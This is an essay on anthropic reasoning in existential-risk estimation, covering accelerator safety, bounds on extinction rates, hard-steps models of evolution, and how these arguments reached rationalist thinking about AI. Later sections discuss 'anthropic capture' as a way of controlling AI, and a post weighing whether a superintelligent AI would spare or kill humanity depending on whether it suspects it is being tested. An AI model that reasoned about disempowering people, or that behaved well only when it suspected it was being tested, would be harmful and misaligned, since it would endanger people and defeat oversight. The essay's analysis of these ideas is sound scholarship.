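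They illustrate the objection from SIA with two universes in which sterilising disasters have half-lives of 100 million and 200 million years. After 4.5 billion years, the safer universe has about six million times as many planets with life (they give 500 million, which is a slip), so on SIA we are probably in that one. They reply that every habitable planet may share some minimum level of danger. SIA could not then favour a safer universe, because none would exist. This is correct, but evidence that every such planet shares this danger has to come from physics or climate science, since a record without disasters cannot provide it.

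The anthropic shadow is harder to apply to AI because there is hardly any record to correct. Ćirković and colleagues list AI among the risks that humans create, and say that we can generally learn little about these from the distant past. Our survival of every earlier technology is weak evidence that we will survive AI, though people sometimes argue from it. If five earlier technologies each had either a 10 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of destroying us, surviving all five favours the lower figure by only 1.6 to 1, even without discounting our survival for observation selection. The evidence is weaker still if AI is unlike the earlier technologies. Another reader of King's essay thought the shadow might work for wars and diseases, but agreed that it could not show how powerful an AI would have to be before it became deadly.

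## Risk estimates designed to escape survivorship bias

Researchers can avoid the dispute over the anthropic shadow by estimating risks from evidence that our own survival does not bias. Fears about particle accelerators gave them a reason to do so. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together, and some people worried that it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm these fears but made them worse. He dismissed the possibility of black holes, but added that the collider might conceivably make "strangelets", lumps of a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself.

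Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined black holes, strangelets and vacuum decay in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They thought theory alone ruled out black holes and strangelets, but was not conclusive about vacuum decay. They also argued from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in nature. Iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying it. For vacuum decay, they used Hut and Rees's 1983 count of about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the region of space and time that could have affected us. RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹¹, so they put the probability that it would trigger vacuum decay at no more than 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

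The evidence from the Moon is fairly safe from selection, because people on Earth could have seen that the Moon had turned into something else. But the calculation for vacuum decay has the same flaw that Ćirković and colleagues found in Hut and Rees's argument, since every observer must find the vacuum intact. This mistake is easy to make. In *Vacuum Decay*, a survey of 20 physicists, 11 said there was zero chance that even arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger vacuum decay, and four of them reasoned that it would have happened already.

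### Dating the Earth

Tegmark and Bostrom's solution, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, was to use the date at which the Earth formed. Vacuum decay ruins a region of space for good, so intact regions become rarer as the universe ages. If the average time before a region is destroyed is τ, a fraction e^(−t/τ) of regions are still intact at time t. Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets would form at that time if nothing destroyed them. The probability that an observer's planet formed at time t is then proportional to

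f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

The estimate does not require knowing how long intelligence takes to evolve, because catastrophes during that time reduce the number of survivors by the same factor for early- and late-forming planets.

Suppose equal numbers of planets would form 5 billion and 9 billion years after the big bang, and τ is one billion years. Early planets would then have e⁴, or about 55, observers for each one on a late planet. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the big bang. Using a published estimate of planet formation, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that fewer than 5 per cent of observers would live on a planet that formed so late if τ were below 2.5 billion years, and fewer than 0.1 per cent if it were below 1.1 billion. The second figure gives their limit of about one catastrophe per billion years at 99.9 per cent confidence.

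They conclude that such a catastrophe is highly unlikely in the next billion years, which doesn't follow. If τ were 1.1 billion years, the chance over that period would be about 60 per cent. But the chance in the next century, which is what matters for most purposes, would be less than one in ten million.

The argument works under SSA if the reference class includes observers on planets that formed at different times. If it includes only people whose planets formed when ours did, the Earth's formation date is no evidence. The argument doesn't need the date under SIA, because the number of people in our position is proportional to e^(−13.7/τ) if the universe is 13.7 billion years old. That favours no decay over a τ of one billion years by nearly 900,000 to 1.

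The result also depends on how late the Earth formed compared with other habitable planets. According to *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation* (2015), the solar system formed after 80 per cent of existing Earth-like planets. *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate* (Lapi, Boco and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates that only a few times 10¹⁷ of the roughly 10¹⁸ habitable Earths in our past light cone are older than ours. In the example above, the ratio of 55 to 1 would fall to 5.5 to 1 if early planets were a tenth as common as late ones. On the other hand, an astronomer pointed out to Tegmark and Bostrom that bubbles of decayed vacuum have more chances to reach a given place as time passes. Accounting for this strengthens the limit.

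### Kent's objection

The version in *Nature* applied this reasoning to planet-destroying events in general. The physicist Adrian Kent objected within days, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, that a planet can't be hit before it exists. If strangelets destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed after 5 billion years and one that formed after 9 billion have the same chance of lasting the next 4.6 billion. The ratio of observers in the example is then 1:1 instead of 55:1, and we can learn nothing about that rate from when the Earth formed.

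On 18 December 2005, two days after posting the comment, Kent withdrew it and promised a revised version. In their own revision, dated the same day, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him for spotting loopholes. They use the Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay, which can ruin a region before any planet forms there. For black holes and strangelets, they use other objects. The planets from Mercury to Neptune have all kept their ordinary form for 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than 10 billion years old.

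This repair doesn't cover events that make a planet uninhabitable without destroying it, such as the runaway warming that worries Turchin and his co-authors. A planet whose oceans had boiled away would stay in its orbit and look much the same from a distance, so we can't use the survival of Mercury or Neptune to estimate how often this happens. Astronomers can measure the rates of asteroid impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts directly, but they have no comparable survey of climates.

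### How small is small enough?

Jaffe and colleagues had suggested that natural events would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore divided their limit of one in a billion per year by 1,000. They called the resulting risk from accelerators, one in a trillion per year, "reassuringly small". Kent replied that the factor was only ten on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review.

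Kent had also questioned which risk limits should count as reassuring. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) calculates expected deaths by multiplying each limit by the world's population, then about 6 billion. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, a paper by three physicists, had put the risk of a strangelet disaster over RHIC's ten years at no more than 2 × 10⁻⁸. That limit allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The first version of the Brookhaven review had described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Its authors removed the phrase after Kent complained.

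British rules on radioactive waste capped the annual risk of killing about five people at one in a million. Kent argued that a consistent policy would require the annual risk of killing everyone to be well below 10⁻¹⁵, or 10⁻²² if future generations count. The leader of CERN's safety panel called it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the population. But Kent's comparison requires only that killing 6 billion people be at least as bad as 6 billion separate deaths. He stressed that these figures are upper limits, and that the true risk may well be zero.

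### When the argument is less reliable than its answer

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a more general problem with such tiny numbers. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument's being sound, the probability we want is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The same possibility would barely change an estimate of 10 per cent.

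The chance that a risk argument is flawed may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The mistake can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The strangelet paper that Kent criticised needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, far greater than the risk the paper reported.

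Several arguments in the accelerator debate have proved flawed. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the selection effect in its safety case, and their correction also contained an error. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that developments in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that accelerators could not make black holes. No single argument is reliable enough to justify a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, yet *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had analysed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) spoke of such probabilities at an FHI conference.

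Independent arguments make a risk estimate more reliable, because they would all have to fail for the estimate to be wrong. The case for the LHC's safety used several. Any black holes it produced should evaporate at once. If they didn't, the dangerous ones would have to lose their electric charge, which current physics makes unlikely. Even then, any that could consume the Earth quickly should also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. According to a calculation in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), cosmic rays hitting the Sun have already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme of collisions about a billion times.

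Ord and colleagues still thought the case incomplete. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a serious flaw is one in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without an argument. But a flaw in a safety argument doesn't make disaster likely, because people may have other reasons for confidence. A strangelet disaster, for example, requires that strange matter is stable, that small lumps of it last long enough, that the collider can make them, and that they have a negative charge. If each condition had a one in 100 chance of being true and all four were independent, the probability would be one in 100 million. The independence assumption is the weak point, since a single mistake about nuclear physics could undermine several of these estimates at once.

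### The human record

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used a much simpler argument, with fewer places for an error to hide. If the yearly rate of natural extinction is μ, the probability of surviving for t years is

e^(−μt)

High rates make a long record of survival improbable. The figures depend on where the record starts:

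| Start of the record | Length | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of surviving | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils in Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk is probably below one in 87,000 and almost certainly below one in 14,000. These bounds cover dangers nobody has thought of, unlike an estimate built from a list of known hazards.

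But survival does filter this record, so they tested how much that could matter. They assumed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past, and considered only histories in which they did. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the limits change by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is. The limit of one in 87,000 becomes about one in 53,000, and the limit of one in 14,000 becomes one in 12,000. If extinctions were frequent, only species that took the step unusually early would be left, and their scientists would find a short record, so a record of 200,000 years would still be surprising.

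The result fails if the step takes a fixed time. If no species could do science in less than 200,000 years, all scientists would find that their species had survived at least that long, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. With an extinction rate of one in 10,000 per year, our chance of surviving that long would be about one in 500 million (they say 200 million). Anyone who takes seriously the possibility that we were that lucky should also allow for a lucky species that develops science early. As evidence that timing varies, they cite art and advanced tools, which appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

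That shows variation in an early step, whereas Turchin and his co-authors count only people from about the last 50 years as qualified observers. Still, the fixed-time model is a problem only for people who take survival as given. On Thomas's view, the original figures need no correction.

Other species provide a check, because we could still be here to study the risk if they had gone extinct. Even high estimates for mammals are about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well within the limits. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. Very large eruptions are harder to reconcile with the limits, since by one estimate they happen every 17,000 years, but they don't seem deadly enough to cause extinction. People in South Africa thrived before and after Toba, the eruption that some think nearly wiped out our species, and most other great apes show no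 sign of a population crash at the time.

### Risks that people create

Cosmic rays can reassure us about accelerators because similar collisions have already happened naturally in places we can observe. We have no such natural record for nuclear arsenals, engineered viruses or AI. Tegmark and Bostrom's list of outside dangers does include a hostile race of space-colonising robots, which could be another civilisation's AI. But Kent thought such robots would be more likely to colonise planets that had already formed than to wait for ages where one might form, so we can't use the date of the Earth's formation to estimate how common they are. It is even less useful for estimating the risk from machines built here.

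The human record has the same limitation, because it only covers dangers that our ancestors also faced. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the standard that gives an upper limit of one in 87,000 per year for natural risks, surviving those years rules out only yearly extinction risks above about one in 35. For an AI that could kill everyone but does not yet exist, t is zero, so the probability of survival, e^(−μt), is 1 whatever the risk.

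Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they need separate evidence for this. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would end in extinction, his odds imply that the risk that year was more than four times the researchers' most cautious limit on natural risk. They also warn against dismissing the dangers of future technologies, including artificial general intelligence, but don't estimate the risk.

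The possibility of a flawed argument matters less for AI if the estimated risk is already several per cent. It matters a great deal if the estimate is one in a billion. It matters as much if the estimate is that extinction is 99.9999 per cent certain, since allowing for a mistake would lower that figure.

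## What our evolution shows about the difficulty of building intelligence

Evolution produced the human brain without foresight, so it may seem that engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce something as intelligent. Hans Moravec, a pioneer of robotics, compared this to flight. Long before people built aeroplanes, birds, bats and insects had shown that things heavier than air can fly. The philosopher David Chalmers has made a similar argument.

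*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of the argument from evolution. The first is that evolution's success suggests the problem isn't extremely difficult, so engineers will probably solve it somehow. The second is that engineers could rerun evolution on fast computers. Both versions assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. Our existence is poor evidence for that assumption, because we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved whether this happens on most planets with life (the easy hypothesis) or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ (the hard one).

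How much this objection matters depends on which anthropic principle is used. Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, our evolution has a Bayes factor of 1 and is not evidence for either hypothesis. Under SIA, the easy hypothesis is favoured by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because it implies so many more civilisations like ours. Even if biologists had evidence that made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times more likely, a follower of SIA should still risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting against the hard hypothesis.

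SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, however. If intelligence usually appeared within a few hundred million years, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. If those civilisations also usually spread through space, one would probably have reached the Earth before we evolved. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SIA intelligence could be some powers of ten rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Anyone who objects to settling a question about biology in this way has to look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't bias.

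### Octopuses and crows

Selection guarantees that everything our intelligence required evolved at least once among our ancestors, but it doesn't guarantee that anything evolved twice, or that abilities we never needed, such as echolocation, evolved at all. If echolocation exists either on 1 per cent of planets with observers or on all of them, finding it here favours the second hypothesis by 100 to 1, even under SSA.

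The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories and use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Since such abilities evolved in several lineages, evolving a crow's brain from the worm's nervous system was probably not extremely hard.

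Luck could still have played a part at both ends. The worm already had neurons, which evolved only once, and it may have had some less visible feature that made later brains possible. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had. At the other end, no second species has reached human-level intelligence. This isn't strong evidence that the last stretch was hard, because the first species to develop technology is likely to take over the niche and keep others out. But it means that convergent evolution provides the least evidence about the stretch from crow to human, which engineers would most like to understand.

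### Hard steps

The dates of evolutionary events are another kind of evidence. In 1983 Carter noticed that humans took over 4 billion years to evolve, while the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion in all. Evolution and stellar physics have little to do with each other, so one would expect intelligence to usually need either far less time than a star's lifetime or far more. If it needed far less, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it needs far more, it never evolves on most planets, and on the few where it does, it must evolve before the star makes the planet uninhabitable and will probably evolve late in that period. Carter concluded that intelligent life is very rare.

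On this view, our evolution included one or more hard steps, transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares such a step to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

One would expect harder steps to take longer, but on the planets that succeed they don't. Suppose a planet stays habitable for four eras. Step A has a one in a thousand chance of happening in each era. Step B can happen only in an era after A, and has a one in a million chance in each. There are six ways for both to happen in time:

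| Era of step A | Era of step B | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | one in a billion |
| 1 | 3 | one in a billion |
| 1 | 4 | one in a billion |
| 2 | 3 | one in a billion |
| 2 | 4 | one in a billion |
| 3 | 4 | one in a billion |

These probabilities are almost exactly equal, so among successful planets A happens on average in era 1.67 and B in era 3.33. The average wait for each step is therefore 1.67 eras, even though B is a thousand times harder than A. Era 5, when the planet is no longer habitable, comes another 1.67 eras after B. Making B a trillion times harder still would make success much rarer but would not change these averages.

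In general, if there are *n* hard steps and the planet stays habitable for a time *T*, the average date of step number *r* on successful planets is

T × r/(n + 1)

The time left after the last step is therefore about *T*/(*n* + 1), which lets us estimate *n*. Carter at first thought the Earth had about half of its habitable time left, which suggested one or two hard steps. In later climate models, roughly 1 billion of the 6 billion habitable years remain, which suggests five. Carter settled on five, or six if life began on Mars. The six are the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria, cells with nuclei, sex, animals and humans.

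There can't have been very many hard steps, which is good news for AI. The chance of completing *n* of them by a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power *n*. With seven steps and 1.1 billion years to spare, about 21 per cent of successful planets would have finished as early as the Earth did. With 100 steps, only about one in three billion would have. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If the last of five steps has just happened and the other four fell at random over the previous 4.5 billion years, the chance that any of those four fell in the last 6 million years is about 0.5 per cent.

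But one hard step is enough to defeat the argument from evolution. The model limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty, so the step to human intelligence could still have had odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

The number of hard steps is also uncertain, because several could have happened closer together than Carter's formula implies. If disasters sometimes wipe out the species that carry an earlier step, planets are more likely to produce intelligence when the later steps follow quickly. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* develops this point.

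### How rare, and why so late?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned Carter's argument into a Bayesian calculation. They used four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. They assumed that the expected waiting time for each was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10¹⁹ years. They then corrected for a selection effect, since only planets that complete all four transitions in time have anyone to study the dates.

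| Chance that an Earth-like planet completes all four | Before using the dates | After |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 per cent | 18% | 0.03% |
| Below one in 10²⁴ | 29% | 89% |

There are roughly 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe, so on these figures we are probably alone in it. The dates rule out very quick transitions, which would have produced us long ago. But they can't distinguish a transition that typically takes 100 billion years from one that takes a billion times longer, so the weight given to the extreme cases depends on the prior. With three transitions, even a 10 per cent credence that success is more than 10 per cent likely requires assuming that none has an expected time above about 40 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this assumption unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about how these transitions happened. They acknowledge that SIA would reverse their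 result.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that there may have been no hard steps. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, 91 per cent of the way through the Earth's history so far. We may have evolved late simply because humans could not have lived on Earth much earlier.

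They also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out, or the first to take it may have prevented others from doing so. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic organelles by taking in bacteria over a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

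This is a good reason not to treat uniqueness as proof of difficulty. It is less complete as an explanation of our lateness, because it doesn't explain why a planet should take about as long to build up oxygen as its star takes to make it uninhabitable. Carter had suggested that the oxygen was a product of hard steps, since living things made it. Mills and colleagues answer that once photosynthesis had evolved, the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time, and that it may happen faster on other planets. But if it often does, most observers should live on faster planets, and our being on a slow one is a little surprising under SSA. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tried a model in which the last transitions could happen only after oxygen had risen. It made quick transitions more plausible but still gave a probability of over 60 per cent that the chance of success was below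 one in 10¹².

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-step model, but they propose a test. If they are right, telescopes should find that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets.

### Life's early start

The origin of life is the step people most often call easy, because it happened within a few hundred million years of the Earth's formation. An analysis from 2002 concluded that life has at least a 13 per cent chance of starting on a planet like ours. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (Brewer, 2008) and *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) found that the evidence is much weaker and that the answer depends largely on the choice of prior.

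Brewer and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2026 using full indexical conditioning. Suppose life starts at a rate λ on each of *N* habitable planets, that each planet has a time *T* in which it can start, and that here it took a time *t*. The likelihood of our evidence is then proportional to

(1 − e^(−NλT)) × λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λT))

The first factor is the chance that life starts anywhere. The rest favours rates that fit the date life started on Earth, but only mildly over lower rates. If *t* is half a billion years and *T* is 10 billion, the best-fitting rate is two per billion years, and it is favoured over even a tiny rate by only about 7 to 1. The date counts heavily against much higher rates, at which life would almost certainly have started sooner. Among lower rates, the likelihood falls towards zero only when λ is so low that life would probably not have started on any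 of the *N* planets.

Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, calculates odds of 13 to 1 in favour of a quick origin, after other researchers dated the last common ancestor of all life to 4.2 billion years ago. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because odds of 13 to 1 would take someone from 50 to 93 per cent confidence in a quick origin, but would leave someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against at 77 to 1 against. A second, independent origin of life would be far stronger evidence, because our existence guarantees only one.

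None of this matters much for AI, because engineers don't have to create life or cells with nuclei before they can write a program. Intelligent life could therefore be extremely rare without AI being difficult. The luck is relevant to AI only if some of it was needed after the first nervous systems appeared.

### Rerunning evolution

The version of the argument in which engineers rerun evolution also needs enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the cost from the number of neurons in the world. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and giving each of them a fruit fly's 10⁵ neurons makes 10²⁴, which they raise to 10²⁵ to include other animals. Depending on the level of detail, simulating a neuron takes between about 1 and 10¹⁰ operations per second. Getting through a billion years of evolution in one year means running everything a billion times faster than life:

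10²⁵ neurons × (1 to 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom give the lower figure as 10³¹, but their own assumptions imply a figure a thousand times higher. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶, and another century of progress at the usual rate would have raised that to about 10³¹. Engineers could need far less computation than evolution did by selecting directly for intelligence, which natural selection doesn't do, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten.

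Forecasters have used such figures as an upper bound. Ajeya Cotra's work on "biological anchors" estimates AI's computing needs by comparison with living things, and evolution is the comparison that gives the highest estimate. The idea is that if no cleverer method works, a search on the scale of evolution should. A year at 10³⁴ operations per second comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations.

The selection effect undermines this bound, and most forecasts of this kind ignored it. If only one planet in a trillion gets from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, engineers might have to rerun evolution a trillion times, which would raise the bound to 3 × 10⁵³.

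### Direct evidence

As of December 2026, people no longer need evidence from evolution to judge whether engineers can build intelligent machines. AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, they write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their developers achieved this with far fewer than 10⁴¹ operations. How soon AI will match people at everything else is still uncertain, but its recent progress is a much better guide than evolutionary history.

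This evidence from AI research is also free of the selection effect, because we would have been here to see the results even if every attempt had failed.

AI's success is weaker evidence about how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence. Engineers found workable algorithms for intelligence within decades, which counts against the idea that such algorithms are fantastically rare, but today's systems learned largely from what people had written. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture that the two great obstacles on the way to a technological society were the genetic code and symbolic language. In each case the code is useless without an interpreter, and the interpreter depends on the code, so both have to develop together. Carter's original candidates in 1983 were similar, namely the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development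 of the brain.

If language was the hard step, engineers did not have to repeat it, because they could start from human writing, which our ancestors' luck had made possible. A machine that reached human-level intelligence without any human data would be better evidence about evolution, because it would have had to get past that step by itself.

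## How anthropic arguments entered rationalist and effective-altruist thinking about AI

Progress in AI has made the argument from evolution less important, but people who worry about AI also use other anthropic arguments. Most of these developed outside academic journals, in the overlapping communities of rationalists and effective altruists. Rationalists discuss how to reason well, mainly on the website LessWrong. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

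### From mailing lists to forums

Much of the early discussion took place on mailing lists. One was the everything-list, whose members discussed the idea that all possible universes exist. Wei Dai, who later proposed updateless decision theory, founded it in 1998. On 2 December 2001, Bostrom explained to the list how the simulation argument differs from the doomsday argument. He also told its readers about five sample chapters of *Anthropic Bias*, which was due out four months later.

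In November 2006 FHI helped start Overcoming Bias, a group blog about rationality and the future. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of it. Sandberg recounts that the blog led to LessWrong, which opened in 2009, and later became Hanson's personal blog.

Armstrong presented anthropic decision theory in a series of LessWrong posts in 2011. He thanked Bostrom, Sandberg and Toby Ord from the institute, as well as Dai and Yudkowsky, whose own decision theories resemble his, and Katja Grace, who had recently applied SIA to the Great Filter. He also thanked Carl Shulman and Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Bostrom also acknowledged in a paper on AI he drafted in 2024. Much of this work came from a small circle of people who read each other's drafts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

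Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) came out of the same circle. It began in 2009 as one chapter of a book on existential risk, and attendees at an FHI conference in January 2011 received an early manuscript. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he attended seminars on the book in 2012 and 2013. He found them frustrating because he thought the book would have little impact, and he now says he was wrong.

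Anthropics is a minority interest on the Effective Altruism Forum. In May 2026 the forum's page on the topic showed only five posts with scores above 100. The highest-scoring post was about the company Anthropic, and the second, with a score of 222, was Holden Karnofsky's essay on humanity's place in the history of the galaxy.

### An AI that thinks it may be simulated

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that an AI's beliefs about its own location could restrain it. If it thinks it might be in a simulation, it may try to behave in ways that its simulators would reward. Bostrom calls this "anthropic capture", which an EA Forum entry classifies as a way of controlling an AI's capabilities.

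A LessWrong post from 2024, *Alignment by default*, uses the idea to argue that a superintelligent AI might spare humanity. Yudkowsky had calculated that an AI that surrounds the sun with a shell to collect its light would lose only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it by leaving a gap for the light that reaches the Earth, but argued that we should not expect the AI to give up even that much. The post replies that the AI would surely assign a probability higher than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to being in a test of whether it spares its creators.

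A reader objected that simulators could want almost anything. They might be testing how efficiently the AI uses resources, or developing a character for a video game. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is in a simulation that rewards it for sparing people, *q* the probability that it is in one that rewards it for killing them, and *V* the value of the reward as a multiple of its income. If the sunlight is the only cost, it should spare us when

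(p − q) × V > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

If *V* is 1, *p* is one in a million and *q* is only 0.1 per cent lower than *p*, the left side is 10⁻⁹ and we survive. If *q* is larger than *p*, the AI has another reason to kill us. The post's author answered that nobody would run a simulation *in order* to see humans die, so most of the tests that count against us would do so only by accident. This is only a weak reason to think *p* is larger than *q*, because an AI that wastes nothing might also do better in tests of something else.

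Losing sunlight is probably not the main drawback of leaving people alive either. They might fight back or build a rival AI, and working around them could slow the AI down while it is still vulnerable. The author thought that a powerful AI would need almost no resources to stop people from building a rival. Another reader thought there was about a 3 per cent chance that a superintelligence would see at least a one in 100,000 risk of something really bad happening to it if it killed everyone. Most of that 3 per cent came from considerations other than the possibility that the AI was in a test.

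If the AI found evidence that its world is real, according to the post, it would refuse to lower its estimate of the probability that it is simulated, because an AI that behaves well only until it sees such evidence can't be trusted in the real world. This explains why testers would want the AI to be stubborn, but not why it would be. The AI would have some reason to distrust evidence that a good simulation could fake, but evidence that would take too many resources to fake, such as the results of enormous calculations, should still change its mind.

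### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) applies similar reasoning to the people who build AI. The "cosmic host" is whoever has the most power at the largest scale, which could be simulators, alien civilisations, other superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists. If we are simulated, there is at least one simulator, and if the universe is infinite, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. He adds that SIA would make a host even more likely.

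The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics complicates the estimate, because it holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Bostrom imagines a quantum coin toss that decides whether a simulator arises. Suppose the simulator would run 1,000 simulations of a civilisation like ours, and one real civilisation exists either way. If only one outcome happens, someone who rejects SIA should be about 50 per cent confident of being simulated. If both happen, in branches of equal weight, there are 1,000 simulated civilisations and two real ones, so that confidence should rise to 99.8 per cent. SIA gives 99.8 per cent in both cases.

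Bostrom argues that the host may have norms, and that we have moral and practical reasons to respect them. He concludes that we should try to make any superintelligence a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with others and doesn't insist on getting its own way. He also suggests that the host may want us to build superintelligence, because it would be better than we are at working out the norms and following them.

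The host may therefore dislike delays that could become permanent. Bostrom compares a leading developer who pauses for six months to check its safety mechanisms with a worldwide six-month moratorium on running advanced models. He thinks the moratorium is more likely to end in superintelligence never being built, because opinions could harden and the agencies enforcing it could grow. He is much less sure whether a later superintelligence would have a better character. But he suggests the host might want us to solve the alignment problem first, because an AI with human values should be easier to share a universe with than one that always wants more, given that people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred.

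As with anthropic capture, the difficulty is that we don't know what the host wants. Bostrom answers that a superintelligence could find out, and would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred that. But unless the host made contact, the AI would be acting on its own theory of what distant or hidden beings want, which people could not check. The AI might also be wrong about whether a host exists. In early tests in 2026, current language models strongly favored human interests, and instructions written from a cosmic point of view did not easily change this.

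### The most influential time in history

People who work on AI risk often believe that the next few decades could determine the whole future of civilisation. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, argues that this belief should make them suspicious of the reasoning that led to it. He defines a time's influence as how much good a person can do by spending resources then, rather than investing them for later. Money invested at 5 per cent above inflation grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, so if later generations will have opportunities as good as ours, people who care about the long-term future should mostly save.

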